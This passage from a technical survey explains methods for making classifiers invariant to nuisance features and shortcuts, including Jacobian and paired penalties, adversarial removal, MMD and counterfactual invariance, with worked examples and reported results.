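A Jacobian penalty can be zero even when a large change in the nuisance changes the prediction, whereas a penalty on swapped pairs measures that change directly. For example, if every photograph shows either grass ($b=1$) or sand ($b=-1$), the score $a+(3b-b^3)/2$ equals $a+b$ on every photograph, so it depends heavily on the background. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is $1.5(1-b^2)$, which is zero at both $1$ and $-1$, so a Jacobian penalty measured on the training photographs is zero. Swapping the background with $a$ fixed changes the score by 2, so a squared penalty on swapped pairs would be 4. Jacobian penalties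 therefore suit nuisances that vary gradually, such as rotation or lighting, better than nuisances that come in separate kinds.

### From TangentProp to matched examples

The idea goes back to *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991), which applied it to character recognition. A small shift, rotation or change of scale shouldn't alter which character a network recognises. For each distortion, the tangent vector $t$ is the direction in pixel space in which the image first moves as the distortion begins. Tangent Prop trains the network's derivative along $t$ towards a chosen value. For an invariance that value is zero, so the penalty is $\lVert J(x)\,t\rVert^2$. Each image has its own tangent vectors, because rotating a 3 and rotating a 7 change different pixels. The method therefore doesn't need the previous section's central assumption that one direction $v$ works for the whole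 dataset.

TangentProp requires a distortion that the designer can write as a formula. Paired consistency losses need only examples of the change. They replace the derivative with a difference, $\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2$, where $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the nuisance. An early relative is *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017), which groups images that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person, and penalises the variance of the predictions within each group. For a group of two, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so the two penalties agree up to a constant. The method measures later shifts in style relative to the variation within the groups, so it guarantees little robustness to changes that the groups barely contain.

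Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, explain why it can matter whether the penalty compares individual examples or only whole distributions. In their example, the input has two coordinates, $x_1=c+s$ and $x_2=s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is a shift that depends on the environment. The label is positive when $c\ge 0$. The shift is 1 in the first training environment and 2 in the second. The range of $c$ also differs between them, so that in both environments $x_1$ runs from 2 to 4 for positive examples and from −1 to 1 for negative ones.

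A representation that keeps only $x_1$ then has the same distribution in both environments within each label, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In a new environment with $s=0$, the positive examples have $x_1$ between 0 and 2. Three quarters of them fall below the threshold, so accuracy drops to 62.5%. A paired penalty would have ruled this representation out, because the same object has a larger $x_1$ in the second environment. It would have allowed $x_1-x_2$, which recovers $c$ exactly.

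Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task with an easy but unreliable linear feature and a reliable feature that requires a piecewise-linear rule. When they added noise to the linear feature of every test example, empirical risk minimisation reached 57.6% accuracy. Three methods that match distributions within each label reached between 55.9% and 64.7%, and the paired penalty reached 77.8%. However, the two examples in each pair shared a value of the reliable feature, so the designer had to know that feature already.

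MatchDG is an algorithm for data without known pairs. It starts with random pairs of same-label examples from different environments and trains a network to place each pair closer together than examples with different labels. Every few epochs, it re-pairs each example with its nearest same-label neighbours in the learned representation. It then trains a classifier with a penalty on differences between the representations of the final pairs.

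On handwritten digits, with training images rotated by 30 or 45 degrees and test images at 0 or 90 degrees, the results depend strongly on the quality of the pairs:

| Pairs used in the penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.7% |
| Random examples with the same label | 63.8% |
| Pairs found by MatchDG | 69.7% |
| True pairs (the same digit image, rotated) | 80.4% |

Chest X-rays from three sources were harder. Mahajan and colleagues created a shortcut by shifting every training image without pneumonia downwards, and did not shift the test images. A version of MatchDG that adds pairs made by ordinary image augmentation raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one source and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On the third it scored 60.6%, no better than ERM's 60.9%. Without the augmented pairs, MatchDG beat ERM on only one source.

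### The coverage theorem

Any of these penalties can miss a direction. Rajput works out the consequence in a linear model, where $u$ is the vector of sensitivities that the task loss alone would produce. The designer chooses a penalty matrix $P$, which sets how strongly each direction counts, and training finds the $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w-u\rVert^2+\lambda\,w^\top P\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=(I+2\lambda P)^{-1}u .$$

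The *drift* is $w^\top\Sigma_\Delta w$, the average squared change in the output when the nuisance moves the input after deployment. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ shrinks to zero in every direction that $P$ penalises and keeps its original value in every direction that $P$ does not penalise. This proves the theorem that the drift goes to zero for every $u$ if and only if $P$ penalises all the directions in which the nuisance moves inputs. If $P$ does not penalise one of them, then for some $u$ no value of $\lambda$ removes the drift, because the penalty has no gradient along that direction.

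In this example, $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the nuisance moves inputs along the first axis with variance 1. The three penalties below have $\lambda=2$ and the same total weight.

| Penalised axes | $P$ (diagonal) | $w$ | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| First axis (matched) | (1, 0) | (0.12, 0.8) | 0.014 |
| Both axes equally | (½, ½) | (0.2, 0.27) | 0.04 |
| Second axis (wrong) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.16) | 0.36 |

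Rajput recommends the equal penalty as a default when the designer doesn't know the nuisance directions, because it can't miss any. But it cuts the useful coefficient from 0.8 to 0.27. Reducing its drift to the matched penalty's 0.014 requires $\lambda=4$, which lowers the useful coefficient to 0.16. As $\lambda$ grows further, both coefficients approach zero, and the limit is again the collapsed network, which has no drift because it predicts nothing. Drift alone is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a penalty, which is why Rajput's recipe caps the penalty relative to the task loss.

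### When the nuisance predicts the label

The theorem concerns shifts that preserve the label, such as sensor noise or a different stain on a tissue slide, and Rajput explicitly leaves spurious correlation out of scope. Changing a spuriously correlated feature can also preserve the label, as when a cow is pasted onto sand, but the theorem assumes that training pulls $w$ towards a fixed target $u$. This assumption is a problem when the data contain a shortcut, because the best weight for one feature then depends on how much the model uses the other.

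A small least-squares example shows which parts of the result still hold when the network sees the animal imperfectly. The label is $\pm1$, and the background $z=\pm1$ agrees with it in 90% of photographs, as before. The network now sees the animal as the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the fitted weights and the share of cows on sand that the model misclassifies. The penalised rows use a very large $\lambda$.

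| Penalised weight | Animal weight | Background weight | Error on cows on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.59 | 89% |
| Background | 0.50 | 0 | 16% |
| Both equally | near 0 | 0.8 × animal weight | 42% |
| Animal | 0 | 0.80 | 100% |

The penalty must still cover the nuisance direction, and penalising the wrong axis now does more harm. In the theorem's linear model, that mistake left the drift unchanged. Here it raises the background weight from 0.59 to 0.80, because the model uses the background to replace the information it has lost about the animal.

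The equal penalty is much less useful for a classifier. It drives the drift to zero, but the predicted class depends only on the sign of the score, which doesn't change when both weights shrink together. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and it settles at 0.8. The matched penalty does much better on cows on sand, but it lowers average accuracy on data like the training set from 91% to 84%.

More data wouldn't remove the background weight from the unpenalised model. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026), a companion preprint, models the label as the sum of a signal, a nuisance multiplied by $\rho$, and noise, all Gaussian. Any predictor that ignores the nuisance has an expected squared error at least $\rho^2$ above the best possible, so ordinary training keeps some sensitivity to it even with unlimited data. Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on whether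 the relationship between the nuisance and the label still holds after deployment, which we can't tell from the training data.

### Deep networks and estimated directions

The proofs are for linear models, and experiments with deep networks only partly support the theorem. Rajput added noise along 16 known directions to images of clothing. Projecting out the right directions in the network gave 75.8% accuracy on noisy test images, compared with 44.1% for wrong directions and 39.9% with no protection. Training with a penalty gave 64.6% for the right directions and 61.8% for the wrong ones, compared with 44.0% without a penalty, so most of the improvement evidently came from something other than the choice of direction. Rajput attributes this to using a moderate $\lambda$, which is far from the limit that the theorem describes. How to train a penalty that matches the projection remains an open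 problem.

In each of Rajput's fifteen comparisons, at least one penalty improved the main metric, but the count is weak evidence that the penalties help. In one comparison, a speech recogniser's word error rate fell from 23.26% to 14.63%. A penalty on the wrong directions reached 14.03%, and a second training run with no penalty reached 13.91%.

Results are more encouraging on a test of detecting duplicate functions in program code. The nuisance is the choice of variable names, so the designer knows exactly which parts of the input to penalise. After the variables were renamed, the network trained with this penalty kept 93.8% of its accuracy, compared with 83.0% without a penalty and 73.8% with a penalty on the meaningful parts of the code. These figures come from a single random seed.

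Usually the designer has to estimate the directions. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026), a follow-up preprint, defines a trust ratio $\tau=\varepsilon/\gamma$ for judging whether the estimate is good enough to use. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the estimated displacement covariance, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the variance along the weakest direction the designer wants to penalise and the variance along the strongest direction left alone. If this gap is small, sampling noise can easily swap the two directions. When $\tau$ is below one half and sensitivities lie within the true nuisance directions, using estimated directions adds drift at most proportional to $\tau^2$. The preprint proposes matching the estimated directions when $\tau$ is small, spreading the penalty evenly when it is large, and blending the two approaches in between.

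The main test uses a network that recognises human activities from motion sensors. Rajput estimated nuisance directions from distorted copies of the recordings, projected them out of the network's 96-dimensional embeddings and trained a logistic classifier on the result. Always using the estimate made results worse in all six cells of the experiment. The same procedure improved results in all six cells on clothing images, where the nuisance was small rotations.

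The trust rule did better than always projecting in all six activity-recognition cells, but it beat doing nothing in only three. These experiments used projection, as in the previous section, rather than a training penalty, so they are better evidence about the estimated directions than about Jacobian penalties.

Rajput attributes the damage to the nuisance and the activity sharing directions in the embedding. If that is right, estimating the nuisance direction better wouldn't have been enough to prevent it, because even a perfectly estimated direction can still carry information about the activity, which $\tau$ doesn't measure.

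### SITAR: targeted noise without nuisance labels

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) presents SITAR, a method intended to find the nuisance directions without nuisance labels, pairs or known distortions. SITAR first needs a representation in which each coordinate controls one property of the image. For this it uses a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it, with a penalty that encourages the coordinates to be independent. It then computes $r_j$, the absolute correlation between each coordinate $z_j$ and the label over the current batch, and treats a high $r_j$ as a sign of a shortcut.

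The classifier then sees each vector twice, once as it is and once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\alpha r_j$ on coordinate $j$. The loss asks for the right label on the noisy copy and penalises the squared difference between the two outputs. By the derivation at the start of this section, for small $\alpha$ that difference is approximately

$$\alpha^2\sum_j r_j^2\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\Big\rVert^2,$$

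which is a Jacobian penalty concentrated on the coordinates that correlate with the label. Adding noise while training on the correct label should have a similar effect according to Pal and colleagues' expansion. In their ablation, however, SITAR without the difference term performed no better than ERM.

The first test of the method uses coloured digits. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and colour agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the training images. The last two columns give accuracy on test images where colour no longer follows the training pattern.

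| $\rho$ | ERM, same distribution | SITAR, same distribution | ERM, shifted | SITAR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no shortcut) | 74.4% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 0.9 | 83.2% | 72.1% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 1.0 (no exceptions) | 100% | 70.8% | 0% | 70.3% |

A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can't score above 75%. SITAR comes close to that limit even when the training data contain no exceptions. Adding equal noise to all coordinates brought no improvement. When there was no shortcut to remove, SITAR lowered the score by about 5 points.

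Pal and colleagues again removed every exception from the training set for their tests on photographs, leaving, for example, only blonde women and men who aren't blond. The comparison includes Chroma-VAE, which sets aside part of the compressed vector for shortcuts and discards that part. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task (nuisance) | ERM | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
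| Attractiveness (smiling) | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

The first two gains over ERM are large. On Waterbirds, 31% accuracy is still worse than guessing, which Pal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few coordinates. With a pretrained image network and the standard training set, which includes exceptions, SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds. That is close to the 86.7% of JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It is below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained by retraining the last layer on balanced data. SITAR trains without nuisance labels, but this comparison used them to select the model on validation data. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, SITAR's lead over ERM (83.3% against 81.6%) is smaller than the variation between its runs.

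One objection to SITAR is that a core feature should also correlate with the label, often more strongly than the shortcut does. In the collection of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, the animal's correlation with the label is 1 and the background's is 0.8. If each occupied one coordinate, SITAR would wrongly penalise the animal more than the background, with weights of 1 and 0.64.

The method works only if the core feature is spread across several coordinates. Suppose ten independent coordinates together determine the animal, each with a correlation of about 0.32. Each then gets a weight of 0.1, and the penalty falls mainly on the background. Something similar happened with the coloured digits, where a single coordinate with a correlation of 0.72 controlled colour, while several weakly correlated ones controlled shape. The benchmark also favours the method, because the wrong labels limit the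 correlation between shape and label to 0.5, while colour at $\rho=0.9$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label.

SITAR thus assumes that shortcuts are compact and core features are diffuse. This fits the evidence that networks tend to learn features that are easy to extract, but the training data can't confirm it. The photographs of blonde women and non-blond men could be used to classify hair colour, with gender as the nuisance, or gender, with hair colour as the nuisance. The images would be divided into the same two classes either way, so SITAR would learn the same classifier for both tasks, even though they require opposite answers for a blond man. Nuisance labels wouldn't help, since they coincide with the class labels in every image. Distinguishing the two tasks requires exceptions, pairs or outside knowledge.

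## Making predictions statistically independent of the nuisance

A model's predictions are statistically independent of the background if they have the same distribution on grass as on sand, either across all photographs (marginal independence) or among the photographs of each animal (conditional independence). Both conditions are stronger than zero covariance, which only makes the average prediction the same on grass and sand.

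The designer can impose independence on the prediction alone or on the representation, which also protects any head trained on it later.

Either way, the penalty has to measure how much two distributions differ. It can use a second network trained to tell the groups apart, or a distance computed directly from the examples in each batch.

### Training against an adversary

The second network is called an adversary. It is a small classifier $d$ that tries to predict $Z$ from the representation, while the encoder (the layers that compute $\phi$) tries to make it fail:

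$$\min_{d}\;L\big(d(\phi(x)),Z\big),\qquad \min_{\phi,h}\;\ell\big(h(\phi(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(d(\phi(x)),Z\big).$$

Here $L$ is the adversary's loss. A trick called gradient reversal does both minimisations in a single training step:

1. The encoder computes the representation. The head predicts the label from it and the adversary predicts the background.
2. The adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers its loss.
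3. The adversary's gradient then passes back to the encoder through a layer that multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The encoder therefore moves in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, while the gradient of the task loss reaches it unchanged.

If the adversary were optimal, its average cross-entropy loss would equal $H(Z\mid\phi)$, the uncertainty about the background that remains once the representation is known. The encoder would then minimise the mutual information $I(\phi;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid\phi)$, which is zero exactly when $\phi$ and $Z$ are independent. A real adversary has a higher loss than the optimal one, so using its loss in place of $H(Z\mid\phi)$ underestimates the mutual information.

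The two networks may also keep adjusting to each other without converging. Suppose the representation is a single number $sz$, where $z$ is $+1$ on grass and $-1$ on sand, and $s$ is how strongly the encoder passes on the background. The adversary multiplies this number by $c$ and predicts "grass" if the result is positive. Its predictions are all correct when $s$ and $c$ have the same sign, and all wrong when the signs differ.

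If both start at 1, gradient reversal lowers $s$ and raises $c$ until $s$ drops below zero and the adversary is always wrong. Training then lowers $c$ until it is negative too, and the adversary is right again. With $\lambda=1$, no task loss and very small steps, $s^2+c^2$ stays at 2 and the point $(s,c)$ circles the origin forever. The adversary fails regularly, but $s$ is almost never zero, so a new adversary could nearly always be trained to predict the background perfectly.

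### A defeated adversary doesn't prove removal

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this gap by training small recurrent networks on tweets. In one task, a network predicted a tweet's sentiment while an adversary tried to predict its author's race, using dialect as a proxy for race. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

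After 50 passes over the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same data. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

| Task, hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
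|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on sentiment and race, but with ten adversaries, or with $\lambda$ raised to 5, the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate in the training data, enlarging the adversary increased the leak from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

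These are small networks from 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. In any architecture, however, chance accuracy shows only that one adversary failed at one moment in its training.

A guarantee has to cover every possible adversary. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) bounds how much a decision can depend on an attribute by the lowest error that any classifier could achieve in predicting that attribute from the representation. We can treat any yes-or-no decision as a guess at the attribute, so if the best possible classifier has accuracy $\alpha$, averaged over the two groups, the share of positive decisions can't differ between them by more than $2\alpha-1$. An accuracy of 56% gives a limit of 12 percentage points, but this limit isn't guaranteed for the tweets, because a better attacker might exist.

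Later methods have improved on gradient reversal, at least on small image datasets. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) compares methods on pictures of chairs in four orientations, with orientation as the nuisance. A two-layer network trained afterwards to predict orientation from the representation was 69% accurate after gradient reversal, 52% after a mutual-information penalty and 46% after a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance explained below. The paper's own method multiplies the representation by a learned mask and updates the adversary ten times for each update of the other parts. It reduced the network's accuracy to 25%, which is chance.

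*Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar gap for rotated digits. A classifier recovered the rotation angle 38–39% of the time after three earlier methods were applied, and 20% of the time, which is chance, after the paper's own method. That method splits the representation into a part for the label and a part for everything else. It needs no nuisance labels, but without them it can't distinguish a predictive nuisance from a core feature, so it can't remove a shortcut.

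### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no second network. Take a class of functions, compute each function's average over the photographs on sand and over those on grass, and find the largest difference between the two averages. For a suitable class this has a closed form in terms of a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two points are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v).$$

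The points $u,u'$ come from the group with $Z=0$ and $v,v'$ from the group with $Z=1$. If points are as similar across the groups as they are within them, the terms cancel. With the common Gaussian kernel $k(u,v)=\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose half the photographs on sand have a score of $-1$ and half $+1$, while every photograph on grass has a score of 0. Both groups have a mean score of zero, so a covariance penalty would be zero. With $\gamma=1$, the average similarity is 0.57 within the sand group, 1 within the grass group and 0.61 between them. The squared MMD is therefore $0.57+1-2\times0.61$, or about 0.35.

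The kernel width $\gamma$ strongly affects both the penalty and its gradient. At $\gamma=10$ the kernel barely distinguishes between the points, and the squared MMD in this example falls to about 0.00007. At $\gamma=0.1$ it rises to 1.5, but its gradient is almost zero because no point is close enough to the other group to be drawn towards it. Shrinking the activations has the same effect as widening the kernel, so the network can lower this penalty without reducing its dependence on the nuisance, as it can with other penalties that depend on the scale of the activations.

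Akash, Lokhande and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss*, address this weakness with a loss that pulls together examples with different nuisance values and pushes apart examples with the same value. For a binary nuisance that splits the data in half, they prove that this loss equals an MMD plus a term that penalises the collapse of all the points into one.

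They developed the loss because of a similar problem with mutual-information penalties. Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so designers often minimise an upper bound on it. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$I(\phi;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(\phi)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid\phi,Z)\big].$$

The first term compresses the representation, and the second rewards a decoder for reconstructing the input from both the representation and the nuisance. Because the decoder is given the nuisance, the encoder does not need to store it. But the compression term does not use $Z$. When Akash and colleagues increased the weight on this term, the representations collapsed or formed small clusters, each dominated by one nuisance value, which made the nuisance easier to recover.

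### What marginal independence costs

In the collection of 1,000 photographs, 90% of those taken on grass show cows, compared with 10% of those taken on sand. A perfect classifier therefore predicts "cow" far more often on grass, so its predictions are not marginally independent of the background.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, work out the cost of enforcing it. Let $p$ be the share of photographs that the classifier labels "cow", which marginal independence makes the same on both backgrounds. On grass the true share is 0.9, so the classifier must be wrong about at least $|0.9-p|$ of the photographs. On sand it must be wrong about at least $|p-0.1|$. For any $p$,

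$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{grass}}+\mathrm{err}_{\text{sand}}\;\ge\;|0.9-p|+|p-0.1|\;\ge\;0.8.$$

So at least one background has an error rate of 40% or more, however good the network is. Since half the photographs are on grass, overall accuracy can't exceed 60%. If a weaker penalty lets the share of "cow" answers differ by up to $\delta$ between the backgrounds, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls from $0.8$ to $0.8-\delta$.

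A classifier could reach 60% by correctly labelling every cow on sand but only 250 of the 450 cows on grass, and every camel on grass but only 250 of the 450 camels on sand. It would then label half the photographs on each background "cow", as required, but it would have replaced the original shortcut with the reverse one. A classifier that uses only the animal can satisfy marginal independence only by labelling cows and camels the same way.

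Conditional independence allows a perfect classifier, which predicts "cow" for every cow on either background. When the classifier is imperfect, however, its predictions can be more reliable on one background than on the other. In the previous section, a model that ignored the background and had imperfect information about the animal misclassified 16% of the animals. Its "cow" predictions were right 98% of the time on grass but only 37% of the time on sand, because cows are rare there. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites the general result that, if the label's frequency differs between groups, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can have both equal error rates given the label and equally reliable predictions across groups. Ignoring the background therefore discards information that is useful as long as the training pattern holds.

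Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, compared the two kinds of independence on coloured images of the digits 5, 6 and 9. Each digit had two colours of its own in training, so the colour determined the digit. Exact marginal independence would then leave no information about the digit at all. Their conditional penalty uses the identity

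$$I(\phi;Z\mid Y)=I(Z;\{\phi,Y\})-I(Z;Y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the first is enough. Galstyan and colleagues replace the first term with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel generalisation of covariance.

With the conditional penalty, the network quickly reached up to 95% accuracy on digits in familiar, new and swapped colours. With the marginal penalty, it took up to 30 passes over the data to exceed 90%, presumably because the task loss first had to overcome the penalty. Both versions often went back to using colour when trained for longer.

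Galstyan and colleagues found no reliable way to choose when to stop training. Picking the model with the best accuracy on familiar colours gave 100% accuracy on those colours and 34.3% on swapped ones. Picking it by accuracy on new colours gave about 96% on all three sets, but required the kind of data the method is meant to do without.

### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Conditional independence looks like the obvious choice so far, but in some datasets a sound classifier violates it. Veitch and colleagues show that the right choice depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Their argument has four steps:

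1. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if the nuisance had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$.
2. Split the input into the part that the nuisance doesn't affect, written $X_Z^{\perp}$, and the rest. A counterfactually invariant predictor can depend only on $X_Z^{\perp}$.
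3. The causal structure of the data determines whether $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of $Z$ overall or only among examples with the same label.
4. Any function of $X_Z^{\perp}$ has the same independence. A counterfactually invariant predictor must therefore have it too, and a designer can test for it in ordinary data.

In the *anti-causal* graph, the label causes the input. In the cow photographs, for example, the species determines how the animal looks. In a film review, the reviewer's star rating shapes the words, and the film's genre is the nuisance. Genre and rating may be correlated, for example because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to everything. But the genre is connected to $X_Z^{\perp}$ only through the rating, so the two are conditionally independent given the rating.

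In the *causal* graph, the input causes the label. For example, readers vote a product review helpful because of what it contains, and the nuisance is the review's sentiment, positive or negative. The type of product might influence both the sentiment and the votes. In this graph, $X_Z^{\perp}$, say the quality of the argument, is independent of sentiment over all reviews but not among reviews with the same label.

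Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well argued. Suppose also that all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones are about books, and that readers vote a review helpful if it is well argued or about a book. Among helpful reviews, all the negative ones are well argued, compared with half of the positive ones. A predictor that uses only how well a review is argued would satisfy marginal independence, but a conditional penalty would wrongly increase its loss.

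| How the data arise | Independence that counterfactual invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Conditional |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the nuisance | Marginal |
| The input causes the label, and the data include only examples selected by label and nuisance | Conditional, if the association is purely spurious |

"Purely spurious" means that, for a given value of the nuisance, $X_Z^{\perp}$ contains everything in the input that helps predict the label. The corresponding penalties are

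$$\Omega_{\text{marginal}}=\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\;P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big),$$

$$\Omega_{\text{conditional}}=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\;P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big).$$

A zero penalty is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't guarantee it, because the penalty compares groups, while counterfactual invariance is defined for individual examples. Suppose half the animals of each species on each background have spotted coats ($s=+1$) and half have plain coats ($s=-1$), and the score is $y+0.5\,s\,z$. Among cows, half the scores are 1.5 and half are 0.5 on either background, so the conditional penalty is zero. But moving a spotted cow from grass to sand lowers its score from 1.5 to 0.5. Veitch and colleagues add that the relationship between a zero penalty and counterfactual invariance can also fail if the training data lack some values of the nuisance,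 or if an unrecorded factor influences both the nuisance and the input.

More ordinary data cannot close this gap because it never includes the same example with two nuisance values. Edited examples can help. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes an anti-causal graph and uses a language model at test time to rewrite the parts of a text that express the shortcut. In one example, a classifier predicts a person's occupation from their biography, and gender is the shortcut. The approach assumes that the designer knows the shortcut and its possible values.

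Counterfactual invariance also protects against some changes in the data after deployment. Veitch and colleagues consider new datasets with the same causal graph and label frequencies, but a different spurious link between label and nuisance. In the anti-causal case, they prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data is also the best one on every such dataset. In the causal case, the result needs further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious.

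### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with BERT, a language model from 2018. In their experiment with the altered words "the" and "a", the label is the review's score, so the data are anti-causal. As the theory predicts for such data, the conditional penalty gave a lower flip rate (1.4%) than the marginal one (2.8%). Strong marginal penalties could also stabilise the predicted probabilities, but they made accuracy very low.

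This dataset was a fairly easy case for the marginal penalty. The nuisance matched the label in 30% of the training reviews, so the label's frequency differed by 0.4 between the two groups. Zhao and Gordon's bound therefore allows up to 80% accuracy under exact marginal independence, compared with 60% for the cow photographs.

The next experiments used real product reviews with sentiment as the nuisance. The model predicted whether readers found the review helpful in the causal case, and whether the product was clothing in the anti-causal case. Veitch and colleagues then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The penalty that matched the causal graph reduced this change in both cases. In the anti-causal case, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty, as one would expect if the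 penalty encourages a reverse shortcut.

The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier fell below chance once the link reversed strongly enough. The penalised models were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. However, Veitch and colleagues set the strength of the spurious link themselves, and swapping adjectives from a fixed list is a narrow test of sensitivity to sentiment.

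The link was already present in the sentence pairs with negation words, which come from the MNLI dataset. The annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label, so this is an anti-causal task. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. Of the three experiments, this one provides the best evidence that the distinction matters for shortcuts that arise by accident.

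### Reweighting the data before applying the penalty

The conditional penalty, like the within-label covariance penalty, is noisy when a batch contains only a few examples of a rare combination. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, and even the rarest combination in their review data made up about 15% of the examples.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid splitting the data by label. They start from the same anti-causal graph but first weight each example by

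$$u(y,z)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,\,Z=z)}.$$

A cow on grass gets a weight of $0.25/0.45\approx0.56$ and a cow on sand a weight of $0.25/0.05=5$. Each of the four combinations then counts as 250 photographs, so cows are equally common on both backgrounds. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound is therefore zero in the weighted data, and a good classifier can satisfy marginal independence. Makar and colleagues apply the weights to both the task loss and a marginal MMD penalty on the representation.

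Makar and colleagues prove that the weights alone would be enough with unlimited data and a core feature that the network can recover exactly, because the best predictor on the weighted data would then use only that feature. With limited data, weighting is noisy. The 1,000 weighted photographs carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, because the 100 unusual pictures make up half the total weight. The penalty compensates by ruling out predictors that use the background, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples to ignore it. Makar and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, if the weighted MMD is at most $\tau$, the expected loss rises by at most $2\tau$ when the link between animal and background changes.

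A network can overfit the penalty by making the two distributions match on the training examples while they still differ on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ and the kernel width by discarding every model whose MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero, then picking the most accurate of the rest.

Makar and colleagues tested this method on their own version of Waterbirds, where bird and background matched in 90% of training images. It outperformed the alternatives, especially when the test data differed most from the training data. Weighting the penalty contributed more than any other component. The penalty also helped when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, which supports the claim that it makes learning more efficient. The conditional penalty did worse in both settings, and Makar and colleagues suspect noise in small groups is the reason.

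A second test used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Training method | Same link between sex and pneumonia | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
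| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal MMD, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional MMD, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |

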